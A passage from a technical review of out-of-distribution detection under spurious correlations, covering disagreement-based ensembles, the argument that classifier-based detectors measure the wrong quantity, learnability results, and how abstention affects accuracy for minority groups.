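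The improvement was smaller on more complex images. For digits joined to photographs of cars and trucks, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 73.3% with unlabelled images from the test distribution. It rose only to 58.0% when the unlabelled images contained photographs of other objects, such as frogs and cats. On standard Waterbirds, average accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.7%.

In each case, the researchers chose the better of two models by its accuracy on labelled validation images. For the coloured digits, these images had random colours. Picking a single model with D-BAT therefore also requires some labelled examples that break the correlation.

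### From disagreement to a detection score

A detector can average the probabilities from several models instead of relying on one. Suppose zeros are red and ones are green in the training data, and the new input is a green zero. A colour model gives "one" a probability of 0.95, and a shape model gives it 0.05. Either model alone would be 95% confident, but the average is 0.5, the lowest confidence possible with two classes, so the detector flags the image. For an ordinary red zero, both models give "one" a probability of 0.05, so the average confidence is 95%.

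Two ordinary models that had both learned colour might assign the same wrong label to the green zero, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.93. The average is 0.94, so the detector would accept the wrong answer.

Unseen classes are harder because training pushes the models to agree on birds but does not determine how a bird-based model labels a boat. The table gives invented probabilities of "waterbird".

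| Picture | Background model | Bird model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird over water | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Landbird over water | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Boat that resembles neither bird | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Boat with a swan-like hull | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The last boat gets the same score as a real waterbird because the two models agree by chance. If a bird model labels boats confidently but arbitrarily, it will agree with the background model on about half of them. More models would help if their answers on boats were independent. Five such models would all agree on only one boat in 16. But they would need five different features that each predict the training labels well, and a dataset may not have that many.

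The usual threshold also limits what the method can flag. As in the earlier log-odds example, where one bird in ten belonged to a minority group, the threshold has to be low enough to accept some of those birds. Here it has to be 0.50 or lower, so the detector accepts every boat in the table. To flag the landbird, an engineer would have to accept fewer familiar inputs than is standard, and an OOD benchmark would count the extra flags as false alarms.

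The landbird may not need to be flagged at all. If someone can label a few of the disputed pictures, it may be better to keep the bird model and use its answers. In this example, that model would also be more useful for detecting the first boat, because it is only 50% confident about that picture. Disagreement is most useful before such labels exist, or when none of the models is reliable enough to use alone.

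Pagliardini and colleagues' main detection experiment used unseen classes. They trained ensembles of four models on five of the CIFAR-10 classes, used the other five as unlabelled data for D-BAT, and then averaged each ensemble's predictions on CIFAR-100 images. Most of D-BAT's predicted probabilities were below 0.7. An ordinary ensemble, whose models differed only in their random starting points and the order of the data, gave many above 0.9. Accuracy on the known classes was 91.2% for D-BAT and 92% for the ordinary ensemble.

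This result is encouraging, but the comparison favors D-BAT, which trained on images from outside the known classes while the ordinary ensemble did not. Outlier exposure also uses such images and would have been a fairer baseline. The researchers reported the distribution of probabilities only for unfamiliar images, so one can't calculate AUROC or FPR95, which also require the distribution for familiar images. The experiment also didn't control whether the unfamiliar images shared a nuisance with the training data, so it doesn't test cases like the boat on water.

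In a smaller experiment, they trained models to tell zeros from ones and tested them on blends of the two digits, including exaggerated ones far from any real digit. Ordinary ensembles were uncertain only near the boundary between the classes. D-BAT was also uncertain about the exaggerated images, although its uncertainty there varied a lot from run to run.

### The choice of unlabelled data

DivDis and D-BAT encourage different kinds of disagreement, and each group of researchers has an example in which the other's choice goes wrong. Lee and colleagues' example against D-BAT is a head that reverses another head's answers. Pagliardini and colleagues' example against DivDis is unlabelled data containing only combinations that break the correlation, such as landbirds over water and waterbirds over land. A bird rule and a background rule then always give opposite answers, so the mutual information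 between their answers is at its maximum. DivDis would therefore avoid the correct pair, while D-BAT would favour it.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) show in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that both objections are right, but for different data. In a two-dimensional example, D-BAT finds the correct rule when the unlabelled data always break the correlation, and the version of DivDis they analyse finds it when the shortcut and the label are unrelated. Tests on digits joined to photographs showed the same pattern, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the data differed from each method's best case. If the unlabelled data have the same perfect correlation as the training data, neither method can do better than guessing, because the shortcut and the correct rule always give the same prediction.

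This is a serious problem when the shortcut is unknown, because an engineer then can't measure how often it agrees with the label in the unlabelled data, and so has little basis for choosing between the two methods.

Unlabelled data can also introduce a new shortcut. Suppose the unlabelled bird photographs come from a camera that prints the date in a corner. The second model could follow the background on ordinary photographs and predict the opposite whenever a date is present. It would fit the training data and disagree with the first model on every unlabelled photograph without using the bird. Given a landbird over water with no date, both models would predict "waterbird", and the detector would not flag the error. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that D-BAT can fail this way whenever telling the two sets of images apart is easier than learning a new feature. They found that larger networks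 needed a much smaller penalty, which they attribute partly to such networks learning these easy ways to disagree.

Adding models doesn't solve this. A flexible network can fit the training data and still give almost any labels to images outside it. For 20 such images and two classes, there are over a million possible sets of labels. Benoit and colleagues prove that, for *n* outside images, there can be 2*n* − 1 models that all fit the training data but do no better than guessing, even though any two of them agree on at most half of those images. In their experiments on Waterbirds with a perfect correlation, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was 57.1% with either two or five models.

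Using a network that tends to learn useful features helps. Switching from the best pre-trained network to the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. The best network differed between datasets, and accuracy on ImageNet did not reliably predict which it would be. These results concern classification, but a detector based on disagreement also depends on the features its models learn, since it can flag a landbird over water only if one of them has learned to recognise the bird.

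### Disagreement on larger datasets

Averaging probabilities has a drawback as a measure of disagreement. Two models that both give a class 50% have the same average as two models that give it 95% and 5%. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, propose a score that separates these cases. With the sign reversed so that familiar inputs score higher, it is

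$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_k \max_m p_k^{(m)}(x)$$

where $p_k^{(m)}$ is the probability that model $m$ gives to class $k$. With two classes, two models that confidently disagree score −0.95. Two models that confidently agree score −0.5, but so do two models that are both unsure. The score measures only disagreement, so it accepts inputs that leave every model equally uncertain.

Rubinstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five models on ImageNet, training only the last two layers of a pre-trained network. Their own method, SED, needs no unlabelled data and encourages the models to disagree on training images that are hard for the ensemble. The table gives AUROC on two collections of images from unseen classes, first iNaturalist and then OpenImages-O.

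| Models | Averaged confidence | Disagreement score |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 95.8% / 90.9% | – |
| Ordinary ensemble | 95.8% / 91.1% | 59.2% / 58.9% |
| Ordinary ensemble with varied training settings | 96.9% / 92.3% | 92.6% / 88.9% |
| DivDis | 96.6% / 92.2% | 96.9% / 93.9% |
| D-BAT | 96.6% / 91.6% | 97.1% / 93.9% |
| SED | 96.0% / 91.5% | 97.7% / 94.1% |

The disagreement score was only slightly better than guessing for the ordinary ensemble, because its five models rarely disagreed. They gave an average of 1.05 different answers per familiar image and 1.23 per OpenImages-O image. The score became useful when models were trained to disagree, but the best result was less than two points above that of an ordinary ensemble that used varied training settings and averaged its models' confidence, which is much simpler to build.

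The best detector of unseen classes was less accurate on familiar images than a single model (82.9% compared with 85.4%). This is probably because training models to disagree on a labelled training image pushes some of them towards a wrong answer. In the version that best detected corrupted images, the five models nearly always gave five different answers, and accuracy was 1.0%. An engineer could use a separate classifier for the predictions, but the detector would then rely on different models from the one making the predictions.

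Disagreement between ordinary models can be useful if their architectures differ. Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2023), in *Beyond Top-Class Agreement*, compared 19 existing CIFAR-10 classifiers in pairs. On the most heavily corrupted images, comparing the models' full probabilities gave an AUROC of 83.5%, against 82.9% for the MSP and 79.5% for checking only whether the two predicted labels differed. The gain over the MSP is small, and corruptions such as fog and blur do not test for shortcuts.

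### Newer evidence

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) examined the losses used to train models to disagree in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*. The number of disagreements changes in jumps, so training needs a smooth substitute. They proved that two common substitutes can reach their best value without maximising actual disagreement, and note that D-BAT's substitute has no guarantee against this either. Their replacement found more disagreement in almost 80% of the cases they tested, and improved a statistical test for harmful changes in a whole dataset. It could make methods like D-BAT more dependable, but it doesn't ensure that the models disagree because of a useful feature rather than a spurious one, such as a date in the corner.

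*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) found that disagreement between language models predicted wrong answers to maths problems better than a single model's uncertainty did. Disagreement had an AUROC of 77.3% on one set of problems, against 71.8% for uncertainty, and 85.1% against 81.7% on another. The result is relevant here because the aim was to catch errors, whether or not the inputs were unfamiliar. It doesn't show whether models that share a shortcut would disagree when that shortcut causes an error.

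Shared errors remain the main weakness of ordinary ensembles. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on networks that approximate engineering simulations, notes that models with highly correlated solutions produce low uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is wrong.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested this with a simulated robot that pushes a block. They trained three networks on the same fixed image features to predict what would happen next. On familiar data, disagreement between the networks predicted the size of their one-step errors fairly well. On a slippery floor, the error rose to 2.79 times its usual level, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times its usual level. A detector based on disagreement flagged 2% of these runs, fewer than the 5% of normal runs it was set to flag. A change in lighting, which did not affect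 the block's motion, raised disagreement more than any change in friction.

This happened because all three networks largely ignored how the block responded to earlier pushes, where a change in friction would show. Khan and Šiljak therefore don't expect a more diverse ensemble of the same kind to help, and suggest changing the networks so that they use the block's response. Comparing each prediction with what happened next revealed the slippery floor, but only after the error.

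Pneumothorax classifiers could fail in the same way. If all the models in an ensemble rely on the presence of a chest drain and not on the lung's appearance, they will all classify an untreated collapsed lung as healthy, and the detector will have no disagreement to flag.

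## The objection that detectors answer a different question

The remedies described so far try to stop a shortcut from misleading the detector. Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on classifiers have a more basic problem that would remain even if no classifier learned a shortcut. A feature-based score measures whether an input produces unusual features, and an output-based score measures whether the classifier is unsure which label fits. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution, so Li and colleagues conclude that no new scoring rule will fix the problem.

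### Features the classifier never needed

To flag boats, a detector needs features that differ between boats and birds, and ordinary training on birds does little to encourage such features. If boats and birds have the same distribution of feature vectors, no score computed from those vectors can separate them. Using the logits instead doesn't help, because the last layer computes them from the same features.

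Li and colleagues don't claim that unseen classes are inherently hard to recognise. In one of their examples, a network has learned to tell cars from trucks. A dog looks like neither, but some of the features the network uses to recognise trucks may also fit a dog.

The argument also applies when the features overlap only partly. Let $\delta$ be the largest possible difference between the share of birds and the share of boats in any one region of feature space. A threshold that accepts 95% of the birds defines such a region, so

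$$\text{FPR95} \ge 0.95 - \delta$$

If $\delta$ is 0.3, every score computed from these features accepts at least 65% of the boats.

To demonstrate the failure, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the aeroplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10. It classified 95% of test images correctly. When they tested it on dogs, whose features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%. This is a deliberately hard case, because the network only had to separate one kind of animal from two kinds of vehicle. The experiment shows that the failure can happen, but not how often.

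Their ImageNet experiments are more informative about that. They trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using a network's features, with labelled examples of both, and tested it on new images from the same sets. A real detector has no such examples, so they treat this "oracle" as the best any feature-based score could do. They tested twelve networks. Even with features from the largest, a version of DINOv2 pre-trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was below 95% on ImageNet-OOD, the hand-checked set of new classes.

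Li and colleagues go a little too far in calling this shortfall irreducible, because the 5 points are better read as an estimate for one kind of classifier. If unfamiliar inputs surround a cluster of familiar ones on all sides, a distance score can separate the two groups even though a linear classifier can't. The oracle also used only the features just before the last layer, and earlier layers may contain more information.

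The oracle also did better than every ordinary detector Li and colleagues tried, so those detectors left some useful information unused. The researchers attribute much of this gap to irrelevant features. They found the main directions of variation in the features of familiar and unfamiliar images combined, then kept the number of directions at which the Mahalanobis score performed best. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average across four networks.

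The improvement depended on access to the unfamiliar images. With one network, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting textures and wildlife photographs from iNaturalist. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, two existing scores designed to discount irrelevant features using only familiar data, gave little or no improvement on vision transformers, a newer type of network. The earlier example of boats and birds with 99 uninformative features showed the same difficulty.

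*Decodable but Not Detectable* reports a similar gap across 19 settings, most of them unrelated to Li and colleagues' tests. A linear classifier trained with labels could pick out the unfamiliar class with an AUROC of 87% to 100%, but no detector fitted only to familiar data matched it. When the unfamiliar class was newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the classifier reached 88.2%, while the detectors scored between 51% and 60%.

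A bad result isn't always evidence for the objection. In an example from the same paper, office memos were a known class but were wrongly treated as unfamiliar. Removing them from the training data raised one detector's AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%.

### Doubt about the label

Li and colleagues' second point concerns output-based scores. They distinguish label uncertainty, which is doubt about which known label is correct, from OOD uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the input belongs to the training distribution at all. The two are separate factors in the probability that an input belongs to a known class $k$:

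$$P(y = k \mid x) = P(y = k \mid x, \text{ID}) \; P(\text{ID} \mid x)$$

A classifier trained only on familiar inputs estimates the probability of each label, assuming the input is familiar. A detector needs the probability that the input is familiar, which that training doesn't determine. For a distant bird in fog, each of the two labels might have a probability of 0.5, even though the input is certain to be familiar. For a boat with a swan-like hull, the classifier might give "waterbird" a probability of 0.98, even though the probability that the input is familiar is 0.

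Both kinds of mismatch occur in ImageNet classifiers. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so more than one label fits. Classifiers were unusually uncertain about these photographs, and output-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about familiar images, and the scores told the two apart no better than guessing.

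Across 14 networks and three unfamiliar datasets, FPR95 averaged 66.5% for the MSP and more than 60% for each of the other three output-based scores. The results differed greatly between networks. On ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit accepted 80.4% of unfamiliar images with ResNet-50 and 44.8% with the largest DINOv2.

Li and colleagues found even higher rates for BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Output-based scores accepted at least 95% of the examples from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions. But SNLI has the same task and the same three labels as the training data, so the model may well have classified many of those examples correctly. Accepting a correctly classified example is a mistake only if the detector is meant to flag data from a new source rather than wrong predictions.

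Output-based scores also miss most of the information in the features, a limitation that *CORE* (2026) describes as fundamental. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, so with two classes the features can change in at least 510 independent directions without affecting the logits. A boat could differ greatly from every bird in those directions and still get the same confidence as a bird.

Shortcuts add to these problems because they affect which unfamiliar inputs look familiar to a detector. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) sorts unfamiliar datasets by their distance from the training data according to CLIP, an image-and-text model. It warns that this distance can mislead when a classifier relies on texture, colour or background, because a dataset that is far away in meaning can share those cues with a known class. Detectors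 then fail on it as they would on a nearby dataset.

### Outliers, an extra class and Bayesian methods

An obvious response is to train the network on examples of unfamiliar inputs, a method called outlier exposure. When Li and colleagues tried this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, detection improved on most of their sets of new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers they used.

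Outlier exposure also lowered accuracy by more than 10 points on images of the known classes that came from other collections or had blur, noise or similar corruptions. Li and colleagues attribute this to the network learning to be uncertain about a wide range of inputs, including some it could have classified correctly. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also fell, whereas Liu and colleagues had found almost no change. The drop in accuracy therefore seems to depend on the outliers and the training settings.

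Another option is to add an "other" class, which trains the network directly to separate known from unknown classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other", but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. An "other" class is therefore useful when the unfamiliar inputs are roughly predictable.

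Bayesian methods keep a whole distribution over models instead of choosing one. They divide the uncertainty of a prediction into two parts, where $\theta$ stands for a model and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the labels:

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta(y \mid x)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p_\theta(y \mid x))\big] + I(y; \theta)$$

The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual models. The second, called epistemic uncertainty, measures how much the models disagree. Suppose two equally plausible models classify a green zero, and one assigns the label "one" a probability of 0.95 while the other assigns it 0.05. The total uncertainty is 0.69, of which 0.20 is the average uncertainty of the individual models and 0.49 is disagreement.

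Many researchers hope that models will disagree strongly on unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which model is right, and that more familiar data reduces it. With unlimited training images of birds, the distribution over models would narrow to a single model and this uncertainty would vanish, even though the detector could still encounter boats. In a small experiment with images of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, they applied an approximate Bayesian method to the last layer. As they added familiar data, detection performance fell towards that of a single ordinary model.

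### Density models

Density models avoid the classifier, but Li and colleagues argue that they also estimate the wrong quantity. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is unfamiliar are

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{P(\text{ID} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{OOD})}{P(\text{ID})}$$

A model of the familiar data estimates only one of these terms, $p(x \mid \text{ID})$. In their example, familiar inputs are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0, unfamiliar ones have mean 2, and both have variance 1. Scoring each number by its true density under the familiar distribution gives an AUROC of about 85.5%. Treating lower numbers as more familiar gives 92.1%. The density score does worse because it also flags very negative numbers as unfamiliar, although they almost always come from the familiar distribution.

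The same conflict appeared with real images. The Mahalanobis score relies on a Gaussian model of the features. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced its covariance matrix with one that treats all directions alike, the model fitted familiar images less well but detected ImageNet-OOD images better. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet did reasonably well at detecting iNaturalist images but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately even though it hadn't trained on them.

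Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, agree that density alone is the wrong score. They argue that the ratio of two likelihoods is a principled method, not just a patch. But someone still has to choose the second distribution, which amounts to guessing what the unfamiliar inputs will be like.

### What broad pre-training changes

The premise that a network has no reason to learn the necessary features is much weaker after broad pre-training, because pre-training may supply features for boats anyway. Li and colleagues accept that pre-training generally improves detection and reduces the mismatch for the MSP, but they argue that the improvement is slow and that the problem of irrelevant features remains.

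The benefit is also easy to overestimate. In a comparison of 54 networks, some that had pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, had much higher AUROC on ImageNet-OOD than others with nearly the same accuracy on familiar images. ImageNet-OOD comes from ImageNet-21K, so those networks had already trained on the supposedly unseen classes. This may be acceptable in practice, but the result doesn't show how the detector would handle something absent from the pre-training data.

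Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it, and a larger model isn't necessarily much better. On the difficult images that Rozumnyi and colleagues collected, DINOv3-7B did only slightly better than EVA02-L, although it has about 22 times as many parameters.

Their tests with lists of class names, described earlier, help separate the two parts of the objection. Replacing the names generated by a language model with the unfamiliar objects' true names cut the average FPR95 over eight models from 58.6% to 13.8%, so the main difficulty was knowing what to look for. Adding thousands of general dictionary words to the generated names changed the average by only 0.2 points. These results support Li and colleagues' claim about irrelevant features, but are evidence against the idea that large models usually lack the necessary features.

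### When detection is learnable

The objection so far concerns existing detectors. Fang (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, examined more generally whether any algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar data alone. An extended version followed two years later.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, consider a set of possible worlds, each with one familiar and one unfamiliar distribution. An algorithm $A$ receives $n$ familiar examples, $S$. Detection is learnable if some algorithm satisfies

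$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R^\alpha(A(S)) - \inf_h R^\alpha(h)\Big] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0$$

in every world and for every share $\alpha$ of unfamiliar inputs. Here $R^\alpha$ is the average loss when a share $\alpha$ of the inputs is unfamiliar, and $\inf_h R^\alpha(h)$ is the lowest loss that any available detector $h$ could achieve. With enough familiar data, the algorithm must therefore come close to the best possible result whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be.

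Fang and colleagues prove that this is impossible if the set includes every possible world, and that overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is one reason. Suppose 10% of birds and 50% of boats produce the same blurred shape, and everything else is easy to classify. If a fraction $\alpha$ of inputs are boats, accepting the shape as familiar causes errors on $0.5\alpha$ of all inputs, and rejecting it causes errors on $0.1(1-\alpha)$. Accepting is better only if fewer than one input in six is a boat. The training data contain no boats, so a detector can't learn from them which rule is better.

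Fang and colleagues prove that, for detectors based on fully connected neural networks, even detection across all non-overlapping worlds is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. With infinitely many possible inputs, any finite set of birds leaves gaps where an unseen class could lie. They conclude that people shouldn't expect one detector to work everywhere, but they also identify narrower sets of worlds in which detection is learnable.

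Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability by letting the number of examples needed depend on the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They show that detection can still be unlearnable when the two distributions don't overlap, which disproves a conjecture from the earlier work. But it is learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always more than some known distance $\tau$ apart, or if the distributions don't overlap and one of them has a sufficiently smooth density.

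The distance case has a simple algorithm, a nearest-neighbour detector with $k = 1$, which accepts an input if it lies within $\tau$ of a training example and rejects it otherwise. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and as the training set grows, it rejects fewer and fewer familiar ones. But it may need a great deal of data. If familiar inputs fill a region ten times as wide as $\tau$ in every direction, covering it takes on the order of 100 examples with two features and ten billion with ten. Real images vary in far fewer ways than this worst case allows, which may be one reason detectors work at all.

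These theorems are compatible with Li and colleagues' objection. A boat on water may be far from every bird in one set of features and very close to birds in another. The positive results apply when the features separate the boat from the birds, which ordinary classifier training doesn't ensure.

### Catching errors instead

Another reply is that a user may only want to catch wrong answers, a goal that Guérin and colleagues prefer to detecting whether an input is out of distribution. Uncertainty about the label is then often the right thing to measure, because a classifier that gives two kinds of bird similar probabilities may well be wrong even if the photograph resembles its training data.

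Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, treat these aims as complementary. Using runway detection during landing as their test case, they distinguish three kinds of monitor. The first checks whether the system is operating under the conditions its designers intended, the second checks whether the input differs from the training data, and the third looks for signs that the model is failing. In a daytime bird classifier, the first would be meant to catch a night photograph, the second a boat, and the third a misclassified landbird over water.

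This reply is convincing for known classes but doesn't answer the objection when the class is new. Every label a bird classifier can give a boat is wrong, so an error monitor has to flag boats too, which requires features that distinguish boats from birds. Shortcuts also weaken the reply for known classes. A classifier that relies on the background may assign no uncertainty to its label for a landbird over water, so label uncertainty is the right quantity to measure, but the classifier estimates it badly.

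*OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers*, a position paper, argues for a third use, which is detecting changes in image conditions that lower accuracy. In its case study, on outlining polyps in medical images, adding such a detector reduced the expected cost per patient by more than 40%. Yang and colleagues had found that modern detectors are better at flagging known classes in an unfamiliar style than at flagging new classes, even when both are about equally similar to the training images. This is a flaw when the goal is to detect new classes, but it could help in detecting changes in image conditions.

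Li and colleagues also reject this use of classifier outputs. Engineers design networks to give the same outputs under harmless changes, such as a shift in an object's position, so a better network would give a weaker signal of such changes. This seems less serious for catching errors than they suggest, because a correct answer stays correct if the outputs don't change. The dangerous changes are those that produce a confident wrong answer, as a new background can.

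### What remains of the remedies for shortcuts

Li and colleagues did not test any of the remedies for shortcuts, so we can only infer what their results imply for those remedies. Reweighting stops the background from making a boat look like a waterbird, but it still trains the network only to tell birds apart. In the earlier log-odds example, reweighting lowered the network's confidence on the boat to 50% only because the boat's own features favoured neither bird, and the training does not ensure that.

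The objection is weaker against Zhang and Ranganath's penalty on background information. Li and colleagues needed unfamiliar images to learn which features were irrelevant. A nuisance label supplies part of that information in advance, since the background can't help to separate birds from boats in the same setting. The penalty only works for the nuisance that someone has named, and it can't add boat features that the network never learned.

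The objection applies only partly to SPROD, because the pre-trained network it uses unchanged learned its features by distinguishing 1,000 ImageNet classes, including several kinds of boat. For the same reason, SPROD's success might not extend to a rare disease or a new kind of factory defect. SPROD flags almost none of the bald men in CelebA, as one would expect if the network lacks the useful features or if many irrelevant ones outweigh them.

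Training on artificial outliers, such as KIRBY's pictures with the object removed, encourages the detector to use the presence or absence of a bird. These outliers target inputs with a familiar background more directly than a general collection of outliers does. But a lake with a boat on it differs from the empty lakes used as outliers, and the experiment with cups and skyscrapers suggests that the benefit may not extend far beyond inputs similar to the outliers.

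The objection to Bayesian methods is weakest where a shortcut fits the training data perfectly. Li and colleagues assume that more familiar data will eventually single out one model. But if every landbird appears over land and every waterbird over water, a bird rule and a background rule fit equally well no matter how many pictures are collected, so the disagreement that D-BAT looks for may persist. A few birds over the other background can quickly remove it. If each rule gives its own answer 95% probability, each such exception makes the bird rule 19 times more plausible relative to the background rule, and three make it almost 7,000 times more plausible. An ideal Bayesian method choosing between these two rules would then classify landbirds over water correctly, but it could no longer use disagreement between the rules to flag a boat.

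## What withholding flagged predictions achieves

The third premise is that withholding flagged predictions removes shortcut errors at an acceptable cost. Two quantities describe this trade. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. For a score $S$, a threshold $\lambda$ and a predicted label $\hat{y}$,

$$C(\lambda) = P\big(S(x) \ge \lambda\big), \qquad R(\lambda) = P\big(\hat{y} \ne y \mid S(x) \ge \lambda\big)$$

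If a system answers 9,000 of 10,000 inputs and 180 of those answers are wrong, its coverage is 90% and its selective risk is 2%. Any answer about a boat counts as wrong.

### A hundred boats among ten thousand pictures

Suppose a bird classifier receives 9,900 pictures of birds and 100 of boats on water. The detector accepts 95% of the birds and wrongly flags the other 495. The number of boats it flags depends on its FPR95. The table compares an FPR95 of 74%, roughly what Ming and colleagues found for the energy score on Waterbirds, with the 4.7% that Zohrabi and colleagues reported for SPROD.

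| | FPR95 of 74% | FPR95 of 4.7% | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boats caught | 26 | 95 | 100 |
| False alarms | 495 | 495 | 495 |
| Pictures for reviewers | 521 | 590 | 595 |
| Share of flags that are boats | 5% | 16% | 17% |

If each flagged picture takes two minutes to check, reviewers need about 17 hours for the first detector's flags, or 40 minutes per boat. The second detector's flags take slightly longer in total but only about 12 minutes per boat. Even a perfect detector would produce about five false alarms for every boat, because the 95% threshold fixes the number of false alarms in advance. The checking may still be worthwhile, since without the classifier someone would have to look at all 10,000 pictures. But reviewers who see 19 ordinary birds for every boat may stop looking closely.

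Selective risk falls by less than the number of boats caught might suggest. Suppose the classifier also mislabels 3% of the birds, and the detector flags correctly and incorrectly labeled birds at the same rate. Without a detector, 4.0% of the answers are wrong. The first detector lowers this to 3.8% and the second to 3.0%. Nearly all the errors remaining with the second detector are on birds. They can include landbirds over water, which a detector may correctly treat as in-distribution.

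AUROC and FPR95 don't measure the workload, because neither depends on how common the boats are. In a benchmark with 5,000 birds and 5,000 boats, the first detector would raise 250 false alarms and catch 1,300 boats, so 84% of its flags would be correct. If only one picture in 100 showed a boat, 5% of its flags would be correct.

Another problem with AUROC is that it summarises every possible threshold, including ones nobody would use. Suppose the scores of birds and boats follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the AUROC is 95%. The usual threshold then catches about 75 of the 100 boats, and 13% of the flags are boats. A threshold that accepts 99% of the birds cuts the false alarms to 99, but it misses half the boats.

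Flags look much more precise when errors are common. *SpatialUQ* (2026) describes an uncertainty score for image classifiers and applies it to a large set of chest X-rays. The classifier failed on 58.7% of the 1,091 most uncertain images, which made up 4.3% of the test set. But it failed on about a quarter of all the images, so about 25% of randomly referred images would have been failures. Referring the most uncertain images caught 640 failures, only a tenth of the total. For pneumothorax, withholding the most uncertain 10% of images raised the classifier's AUROC only from 0.847 to 0.850.

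### Who gets the wrong answers

The calculation so far treats all birds alike, but abstention can affect minority groups very differently from the rest. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained ordinary classifiers on five datasets with a known spurious correlation. Three were image datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA and a set of chest X-rays. The other two were a set of online comments to classify as toxic or not, and MultiNLI, which contains sentence pairs for which the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other.

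They used the MSP as the score, raised the threshold step by step, and measured accuracy for each combination of label and nuisance. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage fell. The results for the worst group, the one with the lowest accuracy when the classifier answers everything, were much less encouraging:

- On CelebA, accuracy on the worst group fell as the classifier abstained more.
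- On Waterbirds, the X-rays and the online comments, it sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell.
- On MultiNLI, it rose from 65% to 75% when the classifier answered half of all inputs, but the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

A second confidence measure, based on how much the predictions vary when parts of the network are randomly switched off, gave similar trends.

To explain these results, Jones and colleagues define a margin for every prediction. For two classes, a predicted label with probability $p$ has confidence

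$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{2} \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The margin is $\hat{c}$ if the prediction is right and $-\hat{c}$ if it is wrong. A threshold of $\tau$ withholds all predictions with margins between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. If $F(m)$ is the share of margins at or below $m$, the accuracy of the remaining answers is

$$A(\tau) = \frac{1 - F(\tau)}{F(-\tau) + 1 - F(\tau)}$$

Suppose the margins in three groups follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 but different means. A threshold of 1 corresponds to a confidence of about 88%.

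| Mean margin | Accuracy with no abstention | Share answered at the threshold | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 52.3% | 95.6% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 37.5% | 82.2% |
| −0.5 | 30.9% | 37.5% | 17.8% |

In the last group, the wrong answers tend to be the confident ones, so abstention removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. A shortcut can cause this. For example, a classifier that relies heavily on backgrounds may confidently mislabel a landbird over open water. Over a muddy riverbank, the background is ambiguous, so the bird's own features can decide the label. The classifier is then more likely to be right but less confident, so abstention removes the riverbank picture first.

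Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric margin distributions that includes the normal, accuracy that starts at 50% or more never falls as the threshold rises, and accuracy that starts lower never rises. This fits CelebA, where worst-group accuracy started below 50%. It doesn't explain Waterbirds or the X-rays, where worst-group accuracy started above 50%, rose, and then fell. The theorem doesn't cover those groups because their margins were skewed towards confident errors.

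### A fair share of the benefit

Even when abstention helps every group, it may help the worst group least. Jones and colleagues measure this by comparing the real system with a group-agnostic reference, which keeps the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but chooses them at random, regardless of group.

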